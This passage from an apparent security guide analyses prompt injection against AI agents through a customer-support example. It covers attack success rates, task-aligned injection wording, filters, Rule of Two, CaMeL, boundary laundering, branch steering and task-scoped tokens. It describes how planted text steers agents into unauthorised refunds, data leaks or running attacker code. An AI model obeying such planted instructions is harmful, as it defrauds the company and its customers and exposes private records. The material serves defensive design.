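| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Anthropic's card | None | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Anthropic's card | Possibly some | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Anthropic's card | Possibly some | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | Anthropic's card | Possibly some | 43.9% |
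| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Gray Swan's tracker | Unknown | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Gray Swan's tracker | Unknown | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Gray Swan's tracker | Unknown | 94.3% |

Comparisons between the two sources are unreliable because the tracker refers to version 2.0 of the benchmark, but the differences between models within each source are too large to dismiss. Anthropic has an interest in its own ranking, but it tested its own models without added safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have included safeguards. Gray Swan has commercial ties to companies it assesses: it supplies Anthropic with a testing tool and developed 12 of its benchmarks with Nvidia. But it says it pays for its public evaluations itself, and Nvidia's model had the worst injection result iAfrica reported.

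Other published figures measure different things. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, attributes that figure to an OpenAI report of October 2026. It is a robustness score, so the corresponding failure rate is 2.87%. Comparing it with the table would require knowing the number of attempts and the safeguards in place. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks against connectors. Such a test can show that old weaknesses have not returned, but it gives little evidence about whether new attacks would succeed.

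### Cheaper models and plausible requests

Companies often run routine work such as summarising emails on cheaper models than the ones that lead the rankings. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarises a security test of 27 models. The 12 low-cost models attempted unauthorised calls at a mean rate of 0.603, about 3.2 times the mean rate of 0.189 for the 15 flagship models.

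Individual models varied widely around the averages. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5 Air made the unauthorised call every time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made it 98.0% of the time. Among the flagships, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never made the call and GLM-5.2 made it 8.7% of the time, but Mellafe Zuvic also found flagships with unusually high rates. A flagship's price doesn't guarantee resistance, so a company needs the result for its own model.

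All these rates are for *task-aligned* wording, in which the planted text presents the harmful action as a necessary part of the job the user asked for. For example, it might describe a change of bank details as a step in paying an invoice. A cruder injection tells the agent to drop its task and do something else, which the model can more easily recognize as an attack.

Separate tests in the same work compared crude and task-aligned wording on the same models. Mistral Large attempted the unauthorised action at a rate of 0.027 with crude wording and 0.459 with task-aligned wording. For Gemma 3 12B, the rate rose from zero to 0.571, so testing with crude wording alone would have missed its vulnerability. The results can also depend on language. For Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, task-aligned wording raised the rate from 0.320 to 0.520 in English but lowered it from 0.240 to 0.040 in Spanish,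 although Mellafe Zuvic warns that the model's setup may have affected this.

These rates measure attempts rather than successful breaches, because the tests ran in a sandbox where the test program blocked any real effect. They come from one author's benchmark, and the published averages for the two groups have no confidence intervals. The author chose the low-cost group by price and suitability for high volumes, without knowing which models companies use. The results are good evidence that model and wording affect the rate of attempts, but a poor estimate of how often the case helper would fail.

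### From a success rate to a yearly risk

A success rate means little until the company combines it with the number of attacks it expects. The case helper's 1,000 emails a day come to 365,000 a year. If 1 in 10,000 is hostile (an invented rate), about 36 hostile emails arrive each year. When each has the same chance *p* of succeeding and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success in the year is

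1 − (1 − *p*)^36

At 1% this is 1 − 0.99^36, or about 30%.

| Success rate per hostile email | Origin of the rate | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Opus 5, one attempt, in Anthropic's card | 0.07 | About 7% |
| 1% | Assumed | 0.36 | About 30% |
| 18.9% | Mean for flagships in Mellafe Zuvic's summary | 6.8 | More than 99.9% |

The last row uses a rate of attempts, but nothing outside the model would stop the case helper from completing an attempted refund or disclosure. The real figure could still be lower, because most fraudsters may be less skilled than the people who write benchmark attacks. In Gray Swan's November 2026 challenge, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke any of the 26 models at least once. Gray Swan's competitions also collect attacks other than injections, so this is only a rough indication of how much skill varies.

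The assumption that attempts are independent doesn't fit published results well. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. With independent attempts, the last two figures would have been about 38% and more than 99%. A likely explanation is that attacks almost always failed in some scenarios and often succeeded in others. Likewise, 36 copies of the same fraudulent email to the case helper might all fail, or many might succeed. The expected number of successes in the table doesn't require independence, but the chance of at least one does.

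A persistent attacker breaks the assumption more dangerously. The attacker can see whether a refund arrives, change the wording and try again, so later emails may be more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Once a wording works, the attacker can send it 20 times in an afternoon, so 36 hostile emails a year is no longer a sensible estimate either. The calculation is useful for planning around occasional, unrelated attacks, but a company shouldn't treat it as an upper limit.

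It is hard to establish a low risk through testing alone. Suppose the company faces 36 independent attacks a year and wants the yearly chance of any success to be below 1%. The success rate per email would have to be below about 0.028%, or 1 in 3,600. To support that claim with 95% confidence, the testers would need nearly 11,000 runs without a successful attack, and the result would cover only the attacks they had tried. An enforced limit on refunds is much easier to verify, because a tester can check directly whether the payment system refuses a call that exceeds it.

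### The dispute over detection filters

Many companies respond to a bad test result by buying a filter that scans incoming text for planted instructions. Willison is deeply suspicious of these products. Their suppliers typically claim to catch about 95% of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web application security, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. The 95% also depends on which attacks the supplier tested, and a new attack may succeed much more often.

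Filters can be useful without catching every attack. Anthropic reports that improved safeguards in Claude's browser extension cut the success rate of an attacker combining known techniques against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. The earlier safeguards cut it only to 7.6%, so the quality of the filter matters a great deal. The newer safeguards include two filters, and an attack has to get past both. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* treats even a 1% rate as a meaningful risk and describes suppliers that combine filters with limits on the damage an attack can do.

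For the case helper, a filter that really caught 95% of hostile emails would let through about 2 of the 36 each year. With a model that follows 1% of those, the chance of at least one success would fall from about 30% to 2%. With a model that follows 18.9%, it would fall from near certainty to about 29%. That reduction is worthwhile against ordinary fraud, but it depends on the filter and the model failing independently, and an attacker who finds a wording that defeats both can reuse it. Researchers have repeatedly broken published defences with adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, including some defences that had stopped fixed sets of attacks.

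Filters don't help every model equally. In Anthropic's coding tests, adding a filter reduced the share of successful attempts against Claude Mythos 5 only from 0.45% to 0.41%. The number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. A company should therefore test the filter with the model it will use.

Filters also raise false alarms. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate emails, it would flag about 10 of the case helper's emails a day, while a hostile email would arrive about once every 10 days. Staff would see roughly 100 false alarms for each real attack and might stop taking the alarms seriously. If the filter deleted flagged emails instead, the agent would lose information it needed. In one test described by Help Net Security, the filter PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than a specially trained model did, but the agent it protected finished only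 16.19% of users' tasks.

Willison's objection rules out using a filter as the only barrier between a stranger's email and a refund. It is a much weaker argument against using a filter to reduce the number of attacks that reach an agent whose refunds are already limited. If a filter is all that protects a path, the assessor should leave that path marked as open.

### What a pass supports, and when to test again

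A pass supports only a narrow statement, such as this one for the case helper: "On this date, with this model and these settings, 20 wordings planted in customers' emails produced no attempted refunds in 300 runs, and the agent completed 94% of its ordinary tasks." The record should also list the safeguards that were on and the inputs the testers did not cover.

A pass does not prove that the agent would resist every wording, or an attacker with more time than the testers had. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, says that preventing injection is impossible in the general case, although developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A pass on the refund path also doesn't show whether the agent can be made to leak records. A failure is more conclusive, because one completed refund in a faithful copy proves that the live assistant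 can be exploited.

Test results from one setting may not carry over to another, even for the same model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer's screen with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance that at least one attempt had succeeded by the 200th was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

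The team should repeat the test after any of these changes:

- **The model:** a new version, a cheaper substitute, or a different thinking mode.
- **The instructions or the program:** a new prompt, or a change in how the program handles tool results.
- **Tools and permissions:** a new tool, wider permitted values, or a login with more rights.
- **Inputs:** a new source of text, a new language, or a memory that persists between sessions.
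- **Safeguards:** a new filter, a changed threshold, or an approval step that someone has removed.

Some of these changes can happen without the company deciding to make them, as when the support-desk connector's supplier added the refund tool. The program should record the model version and the tool list for each test and compare them with the live assistant's every time it starts. If they differ, the earlier pass no longer applies to the assistant staff are using.

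## Decide whether to remove the access, the outside content or the ability to act

A team that finds an open path can try to make the model resist hostile text, or it can change the assistant so that hostile text can do less. Resistance alone has a poor record. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes work by 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who attacked 12 published defences and adapted their attacks as they went. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. Human attackers in a competition defeated all 12. Models have improved since then, but a company can remove a refund tool now without knowing by how much.

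### Five ways to change the assistant

These changes run roughly from strongest to weakest, and a company can combine them.

The safest choice is to return the assistant to giving advice only, by removing every tool that changes or sends something. The case helper would lose its tools for refunds, email and web pages, and staff would do that work themselves. The company should also withdraw the matching rights from the service account, or a later connector update could restore a tool that works immediately. This option suits assistants that are officially meant only to give advice and companies that lack the people to maintain something more complicated, although a hostile email could still distort the advice.

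An agent that is kept away from outside content can keep its tools, but it may read only what people with authority over the task have written. The case helper can't work this way, because its job is to read customers' emails. This approach suits internal work, such as an agent that changes settings when engineers ask. The company has to filter by who wrote each passage, not who sent it, because a trusted colleague's message may quote a stranger.

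Limiting the data an assistant can read reduces how much a successful attack can expose. If the case helper's program could open only the record of the customer in the current case, a hostile email could expose one record instead of 200,000, though it could still trigger a refund. The agent could no longer check whether other customers had reported the same fault. This change is nearly always worth making because most assistants that handle one case at a time would lose little by it.

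Closing the outward channels keeps private data inside the company, but the assistant can then no longer send messages or look things up. This suits an assistant that analyses confidential material and has no reason to contact anyone. Finding every channel is difficult. EchoLeak sent data out through the address of an image, and Check Point's researchers used a service that supplied software packages. Closing the channels also doesn't prevent changes inside the company, including refunds.

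The company can split the work so that the agent reading customers' emails has no tools, and a second agent uses the tools without seeing the emails. This leaves the company with two agents to maintain, and some detail gets lost between them. The split works well when the reading agent needs to pass on only a few fixed values, such as an order number and a type of complaint. If it passes on a free-text summary, that summary can include an instruction planted in an email, much as an instruction in a ServiceNow ticket led one agent to bring in another.

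### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta published *Agents Rule of Two*, a rule for choosing among such changes. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, the rule requires that agents "must satisfy no more than two" of three properties within a session, to avoid the most serious consequences of an injection. A new session starts with a fresh context window, so the model no longer has the earlier text in its input.

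| Property, in Meta's words | Nearest part of the lethal trifecta | The case helper today |
|---|---|---|
| **A:** the agent "can process untrustworthy inputs" | Exposure to untrusted content | Reads 1,000 customer emails a day |
| **B:** it "can have access to sensitive systems or private data" | Access to private data, with no mention of systems | Opens 200,000 records and reaches the payment system |
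| **C:** it "can change state or communicate externally" | External communication, with no mention of changes | Pays refunds, sends emails and fetches web pages |

An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run autonomously. Meta requires that it at least be supervised, through human approval or another reliable form of validation. An agent may switch from one pair of properties to another during a session if the switch breaks the chain of attack. For example, it could browse the internet first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

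Unlike the trifecta, the rule covers payments and deletions. Willison called it the best practical advice in the absence of reliable defences, but later objected that Meta's diagram labels the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as safe. Meta's text is more cautious than its diagram. It warns that the rule does not deal with an agent's own mistakes, excess privileges or false information in an answer, and that a design following the rule can fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

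The case helper can serve as a test of each pair.

With only A and B, the case helper can read emails and records but cannot pay, send or fetch anything. This combination supports the rule because the worst a hostile email can directly cause is a misleading summary or draft. However, a developer can easily believe C is gone when it isn't, because even displaying an answer can send data out, as in EchoLeak. The company should therefore show the case helper's summaries as plain text, without images or live links.

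With A and C, the case helper reads emails and keeps its refund and email tools, but it cannot open customer records or internal documents. A hostile email could still lead to a refund that isn't owed or a false notice from the support department's address. Neither requires private data, so this pair is a counterexample to the rule. Meta could answer that a payment system is itself a "sensitive system", so this version has all three properties. The rule would then hold, but very few useful tools would be compatible with A and C. Meta's own examples are an agent in a test environment and a research assistant whose browser runs in a restrictive sandbox with no logged-in accounts.

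With B and C, the case helper acts on records and payments but reads only what staff type. It is safe from injection if the company has removed customers' words from everything it reads, including the delivery instructions in their records and the passages staff have copied into the troubleshooting guide. The model may still pay a refund when an apology would have been enough, but the rule doesn't cover that kind of mistake.

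The rule is therefore more useful for rejecting a design than for approving one. An unsupervised agent with all three properties needs to change, but an agent with only two still needs someone to check how each input could influence each effect.

### Plan first, read later

Some designs keep both the outside content and the tools but prevent the content from choosing which tools run. In the ordinary loop, the model decides on its next call after it has read the result of the previous one, so a customer's words can influence the choice. A plan-first design changes the order:

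1. The program gives a planning model the staff member's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails, records or documents.
2. The planning model writes down the calls that the task requires.
3. The program makes those calls and refuses any others.

The plan for summarising a case might be to read the case, search the documents and write the summary. A refund request in an email arrives after the plan is made, and the plan contains no refund call.

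*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) uses an isolated planner to produce a reference set of valid actions from the user's instructions alone. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of injection attacks, the attack success rate fell from 72.8% to zero, with a false positive rate of 1.49%.

A model still has to read the email, but it shouldn't be the one that plans the assistant's actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution Willison proposed in 2023, the *dual LLM* pattern. A *privileged* model receives only trusted instructions and decides which tools to use. A *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text and has no privileged tools. The program stores the quarantined model's answer under a name, which the privileged model can use in its plan without seeing the answer.

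A developer can tighten this further by accepting only structured values from the quarantined model. For the case helper, these might be a complaint type from a list of four, an eight-digit order number, and a yes or no for whether the customer wants a refund. The program would reject any other answer, so the model could not pass on a sentence of instructions, though the values could still be false. A draft reply has to be free text, so the program should show it to staff and never pass it to the planner.

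### How CaMeL tracks each value

A fixed plan still leaves one way to attack the assistant. A hostile email can't add a call to the plan, but if the plan sends a reply to an address in the case, the email can supply that address.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a version of the dual LLM pattern that deals with this problem. The name is short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". It works in four steps:

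1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short computer program that contains the tool calls.
2. An *interpreter*, the software that runs this program, makes the calls and hands any untrusted text to the quarantined model.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with that tool's policy and blocks the call if they conflict.

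If the case helper ran on CaMeL and kept its email tool, the company could set a policy like this:

| Value | Origin | What the email policy allows |
|---|---|---|
| Address on the customer's record | The company's records system | Use as the recipient |
| Address in the text of the email | The customer's email | No use as the recipient |
| Draft reply | The email and the customer's record | Sending to that customer only |

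*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a similar example, in which planted text changes a recipient's address and the interpreter blocks the resulting data flow. The policy works even if the email completely manipulates the quarantined model's output, because the decision depends on the labels. However, someone has to write a policy for each tool. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, warn that an organisation with hundreds of connected services could end up with inconsistent and duplicated rules.

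### The price in completed tasks

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark in early results. Tallam and Miller report that it completed 67% of the benchmark's tasks. They attribute many of the failures to a default policy that rejects any tool call that uses values derived from untrusted text, even if the call is harmless. They suggest allowing harmless reads after a basic check and keeping the strictest checks for actions such as emails and payments.

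Peters-Gill and colleagues found another cause, which is that the planner has to commit to a plan before it sees any data. This was the main reason CaMeL still completed fewer tasks when they switched off all of its policies. On 112 industrial equipment management tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. Better planners apparently reduce the loss, though it remains substantial.

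The same work shows that splitting a task between agents can undo CaMeL's protection. The researchers applied CaMeL separately to each of three agents: one that read a database of job applicants, one that sent messages, and a coordinator. They planted an instruction in the database, and a user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database agent and the coordinator both handled the planted text as data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user and added an email that sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

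Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, protecting each agent separately cannot guarantee the safety of the group if any tool returns untrusted text. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. The receiving planner receives only the instructions, and the interpreter keeps all tool results out of them.

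*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) limits how much private data the model sees. When the agent reads an invoice, for example, a trusted gateway keeps the original and gives the model a reference number and a short summary. The model can pass the reference to another tool but cannot use it to open the invoice. A separate program retrieves the invoice only after approving the exact action. The summary lets the model react to what it finds, which a CaMeL planner cannot do. But a summary can include up to 512 characters from a text field, so an outsider's words may still reach the model, and safety then depends on the approval step.

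| Design | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the design | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| PlanGuard | 72.8% and 0% (InjecAgent) | 1.49% false positives |
| CaMeL on each agent | 12.9% and 0.2% (a multi-agent version of AgentDojo) | 21.6 points fewer tasks completed |
| Multi-CaMeL | 12.9% and 0.0% (the same) | 24.8 points fewer tasks completed |
| SecureClaw | 31.5% and 0.6% (AgentDojo) | 9.3 points fewer tasks completed |

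The rows come from different tests and models, so they can't be used to rank the designs. The two CaMeL rows combine attack rates from one benchmark with task losses from another, and Ma and Schmid's figures come from GPT-4o mini, a small, old model. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the multi-agent test even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks may explain this result, since stronger adaptive attacks have had some success against every frontier model tested in a large competition.

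CaMeL's structure is a stronger argument for it than these percentages, because a call that isn't in the plan can't run, however persuasive the email is. That guarantee holds only if the interpreter is correct. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some indirect influences of untrusted data on a value, and that multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) adds a check on the plan before it runs. It translates an organisation's rules, such as one that every opened ticket must eventually be closed, into formal logic and verifies that the plan satisfies them. This could catch an incomplete plan even when no outside content has influenced it.

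*INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's central idea to agents that run shell commands, with less encouraging results. A fixed gate derived its policy from the user's request alone and checked each command against it. The attack success rate stayed roughly unchanged across five models, possibly because a shell command can do too many things for a simple gate to separate good ones from bad ones. *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to this adaptation, which was not the full CaMeL system. A company that buys a "CaMeL-style" product should therefore ask which parts of CaMeL it includes and test it with the company's own tools.

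### When the next step depends on the content

Plan-first designs suit "summarise this case" much better than "deal with this complaint". To deal with a complaint, the case helper might have to check a delivery, look up a warranty or compare two invoices, and only the customer's email shows which. The planner can write branches for predictable tasks, but if the customer also mentions a second order that no branch covers, the case helper cannot look it up.

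*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such branches work for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where almost every step depends on what the screen shows. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models when a task counted as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. The rate for a single attempt on the same tasks was 28%. Repeated attempts are acceptable in a benchmark, but a failed attempt at real work may already have changed something.

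The obvious remedy is to let the agent revise its plan. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that general-purpose agents must be able to do this to remain useful, but acknowledges that it lets untrusted data influence the plan. *Kaer* (2026), a design for groups of agents, limits that influence by replanning only when part of a task fails. In one of its tests, on customer complaints, the first plan left out some of the data sources the task needed, but the agent never revised it because every part of the plan reported success.

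*Kaer* also shows that attackers can exploit replanning. When agents could explain a failure in free text, planted instructions worked better through those explanations than through ordinary data. A developer who allows replanning should therefore have the program report failures as fixed codes, such as "record not found", and require a new request from the user before the agent gains any tool that was not in the first plan.

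### When the content is simply false

Hostile content can also do damage without triggering a forbidden action. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish *authorisation security*, which prevents actions the rules forbid, from overall safety, which would also prevent harm through permitted actions. They claim only authorisation security for their architecture.

Suppose the case helper's plan includes a branch that drafts a replacement offer if the parcel never arrived. A customer who received the parcel can write that it is missing, and the quarantined model will correctly report what the customer wrote. The false claim then triggers a legitimate branch of the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. They placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and an agent following its plan for dismissing cookie notices clicked it and went to the attacker's site. They tried two kinds of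 cross-check, and their attacks got past both. For the missing parcel, the company can compare the customer's claim with the carrier's delivery record, as it would with a human clerk.

A summary can also pass on an attack to its reader. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final answer, so an instruction in a document to forward a file could appear in the summary and persuade the reader to do it. They also note that CaMeL treats the user's first message as trusted. When staff paste a customer's letter into their request, the planner treats the letter as if staff had written it. A separate box for pasted text on the case helper's screen could reduce this risk, because the program would send the box's contents only to the quarantined model.

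### AI Now's advice and OpenAI's answer

If every design leaves some risk, a company might reasonably ask whether to run such agents at all. The AI Now Institute, which researches AI policy, thinks that in many cases it should not. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf tested whether agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI could safely check outside software for security problems, a job that suppliers often advertise. Instructions planted in the software led the agents to run the attacker's code on the user's machine, despite the agents' existing safeguards.

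AI Now recommends against using any agent that takes in untrusted data if at least one of these conditions also holds:

- The agent can run arbitrary code.
- It can reach security-critical environments, which include the machine it runs on, configuration files and remote services.
- An automated process uses its output without cleaning it first.
- Its output informs decisions that are critical to security or safety.

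The institute considers human oversight insufficient. It expects people under time pressure to trust the machine too readily and tire of approval requests, so their approval adds little.

OpenAI's enterprise guide says companies can deploy agents within limits. It describes a coding agent that has to fix a fault in a private repository and finds instructions there to install an unapproved component and disable a security test. The guide assumes the agent may obey. The repository's rules block the unsafe changes, and the agent has permission to propose a fix but not to merge it. The agent may waste time or propose something harmful, but these limits keep the effect from reaching production.

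Although their conclusions differ, OpenAI and AI Now both tell companies to treat everything the agent reads as untrusted, and both call instructions to the model a weak defence. They disagree on whether a company can build limits outside the model that still hold after hostile text has taken control of it. OpenAI's guide depends on such limits being possible, but AI Now doubts that they are and expects companies to struggle to fully resolve problems that come from the model's design.

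Real incidents partly support AI Now's doubts. EchoLeak got past the checks Microsoft ran outside the model, and an old token bypassed Cline's approval step for releases. However, AI Now's demonstration tested the safeguards that came with coding agents. It does not show that a payment system would fail to enforce its own limit, or that an agent could use a tool it had not been given.

The right choice therefore depends heavily on the kind of agent. An agent with a shell on a developer's machine can produce more effects than anyone can list, and AI Now's advice is sound unless the company can isolate that machine from everything valuable. If an agent has only six tools, the company can list its effects and remove or limit them one at a time. For this second kind of agent, OpenAI's position is better supported, even though OpenAI sells agents and has an interest in calling them workable. Refusing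 outright also carries a risk. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools, as happened when an employee found another way into a restricted Confluence system.

### The case helper redesigned

The case helper needs only three of its six tools to do its job. It starts with 15 open paths from five kinds of untrusted text (cases, customer records, documents, web pages and pasted text) to three outward tools.

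| Change | What staff lose | Open paths left |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent read only the open case and that customer's record | Comparisons between customers | 15 |
| Remove the refund tool and the account's right to pay refunds | Refunds through the assistant | 10 |
| Remove the web tool | Automatic checks of parcel-tracking pages | 4 |
| Replace the email tool with a reply window in which staff press "send" | Replies that go out without a person | 0 |

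Limiting the records is worth doing first because it reduces what each path can expose, although it closes none of them. Removing the web tool closes six paths, since the tool both brought text in and sent data out. The last change adds very little work because staff no longer have to copy drafts by hand. The program should fill in the recipient from the customer's record, so that someone impersonating a customer does not receive that customer's details. The warehouse will also stop shipping replacements at the agent's request, because the agent can no longer email it.

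This version does not need CaMeL, because it has no outward tools left to protect. Four kinds of untrusted text can still distort a summary or a draft, and the only check is the person who presses "send". With 1,000 emails a day and 40 staff, each person would review about 25 drafts a day, which leaves time to read them properly. A strict reading of AI Now's advice might rule out even this version, since it reads strangers' emails and reaches a remote service that holds customer records. But the worst it can do on its own is show an employee a misleading draft.

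If the company later decided to let the agent pay small refunds itself, restoring the tool would reopen four attack paths: from the case, the customer's record, the documents and the text that staff paste in.

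## Put an independent check before each consequential action

If the company restores the case helper's refund tool, the payment system will again receive requests from a model that has just read a stranger's email. The company can't rely on the model to recognise every fraudulent request, so a fixed rule or a person has to check each refund before the payment system issues it.

### A valid refund to the wrong person

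Suppose a customer's $40 parcel really is lost. A fraudster who knows about it writes to support in her name and asks for the refund to go to a new account. A staff member tells the case helper to settle the case. The model calls the refund tool with the correct order number and amount, but with the fraudster's account.

*Capability gating* decides in advance which tools an agent may call. It allows this call because the refund tool is on the case helper's list. A format check also allows it, because the amount is a number and the account number has the right length. Neither check compares the account with the customer's order.

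*Per-call authorisation* decides whether each call may go ahead, based on its actual values. Here the program would look up how the customer paid, find a different account and refuse the call. It doesn't need to determine whether the email was fraudulent or why the model chose that account. Mellafe Zuvic points out that the same check would stop a harmful call from a model that someone had tampered with before the company installed it.

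### Whose permission counts

An action should go ahead only if the user, the agent and the task each permit it. If *P* stands for a set of permitted actions, the rule is

*P*(allowed) = *P*(user) ∩ *P*(agent) ∩ *P*(task)

| Request to the case helper | User may do it | Agent may do it | Task includes it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team leader asks for a $30 refund on the open case | Yes | Yes | Yes | The program pays |
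| A trainee asks about a customer outside their own list | No | Yes | Yes | The program refuses |
| A team leader asks for a summary, and the customer's email asks for a $30 refund | Yes | Yes | No | The program refuses |
| A team leader asks for a $400 refund | Yes | No | Yes | The program refuses, and the team leader pays it by hand |

The trainee's request fits the formal definition of a confused deputy that Siu and colleagues gave in March 2026. They write *R* for the set of all permissions, in which a pair (*a*, *b*) means that *a* may access *b*. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a target although

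(user, target) ∉ *R* and (agent, target) ∈ *R*

In one example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent fetches the figures using its own access rights. The program can prevent this by checking the user's rights before it uses the agent's.

That remedy would not stop the refund in the third row, because the team leader may pay refunds. The customer lacks that authority, but the formula covers only the logged-in user's rights. Siu and colleagues classify such cases as indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction comes from an unauthenticated source and the action does not serve the user's task. Giving the agent exactly the user's rights therefore solves the problem with the trainee but not the one with the email.

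The task's permission has to cover the specific values in an action, such as which card or account to use, as well as the kind of action. Siu and colleagues describe a recipe page that tells a cooking assistant which of the user's payment cards to use. They call this a violation even though buying the ingredients serves the user's task. Yet their combined formula accepts an outsider's instruction whenever the resulting action serves the task, so it would allow the purchase. The fraudster's "new" account raises the same problem, because the member of staff did ask the assistant to pay the refund.

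The program also needs a trustworthy record of the task. If the model infers the task from the conversation, a customer's email can change it. The case helper's screen could have one button for summaries and another for refunds. The program would then record which button was clicked, the case number and the staff member's name before the model reads anything.

### Where the read-only limit disappears

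Keeping the task's limits in force is harder when one agent passes work to another. Surapani and colleagues trace an example in six steps:

1. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The agent reads a message that contains untrusted text.
3. The text asks for something more, such as a payment.
4. **The agent passes this request to a finance agent and leaves out the read-only limit.**
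5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service recognises the caller but cannot tell that an email led the first agent beyond what the user had authorised.

All the logins in this example are genuine. The user gave permission only to read, but that limit existed only in the wording of the request and was lost at step 4. If the program had attached the limit to the request in a form the payment tool could check, the tool would have refused at step 5, regardless of the finance agent's conclusion.

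Surapani and colleagues also recommend that once an agent has read untrusted content, it should need fresh authorisation for each change it makes in the same session, even with a tool already on its list. For the case helper, the program would suspend the refund tool as soon as "read case" returned a customer's email, and restore it only for a refund that a member of staff had started.

### Tokens that last for one task

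A service account's login works for every task, all day. The company can replace it with a *task token*, a credential that permits a few named actions for a short time. One way to produce such tokens is *token exchange*, which the internet standard RFC 8693 describes. For the case helper it could work like this:

1. A member of staff logs in and opens a case, and the program receives a token that identifies them.
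2. The program sends this token to the company's token server, with proof of its own identity and the number of the case.
3. The server checks what the member of staff and the agent may each do. It issues a new token that names both of them, permits reading only this case and this customer's record, and expires after ten minutes.
4. The records system reads the new token and refuses any other request.

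If the case helper passed part of the work to another agent, the server would issue an even narrower token for that agent. If tokens expire quickly, a thief has less time to use a stolen one, but the company must also be able to revoke a token before it expires.

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a small server of this kind and measured how many actions a hijacked agent could perform in 2,000 random scenarios. The agent could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment when agents shared one broad credential, but only 1.5 on average when they used narrowed tokens. This result follows almost directly from the design, since each token permitted only the actions in one small task. The speed measurement is more informative. A check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, so speed is no reason to leave it out. Each token also works only for the program that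 received it, but Dantuluri and Sundi report that a thief who could impersonate that program could still use a stolen token.

A genuine token can still authorise a harmful action. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* with four agents, one of which reviewed proposed actions before another carried them out. They replaced the reviewer with a routine that forged approvals. Without further protection, every unsafe action went ahead. With signed, single-use task tokens and a separate policy check, none did, even though the reviewer was still compromised.

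Safin and colleagues then gave the attacker the key for signing tokens and tested each protection alone. The tokens stopped nothing, because the attacker could now sign valid ones, while the policy check still stopped every unsafe action. They ran this comparison only once, on 60 tasks, but it supports using the token to show the payment system who is asking and for which task, and a separate rule to determine whether the payment is acceptable.

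RFC 8693 covers token exchange, but Dantuluri and Sundi found no existing standard that combines narrowed permissions, short token life, binding to one program and enforcement outside the model. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, covers the authentication and authorisation of AI agents. It would treat an agent as a program with delegated authority and preserve the user's context for authorisation and audit. Surapani and colleagues, whose review runs to mid-2026, list it as a draft. IETF drafts are not standards and can change or lapse, so a supplier that claims to follow this one should say which version.

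### What common frameworks leave to the developer

Many developers build agents on a framework, a ready-made program that runs the loop between the model and its tools. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of two general frameworks, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The aim was to find out whether anything in the code checks the actual values in a model's call before the tool runs, and blocks the call if the check fails.

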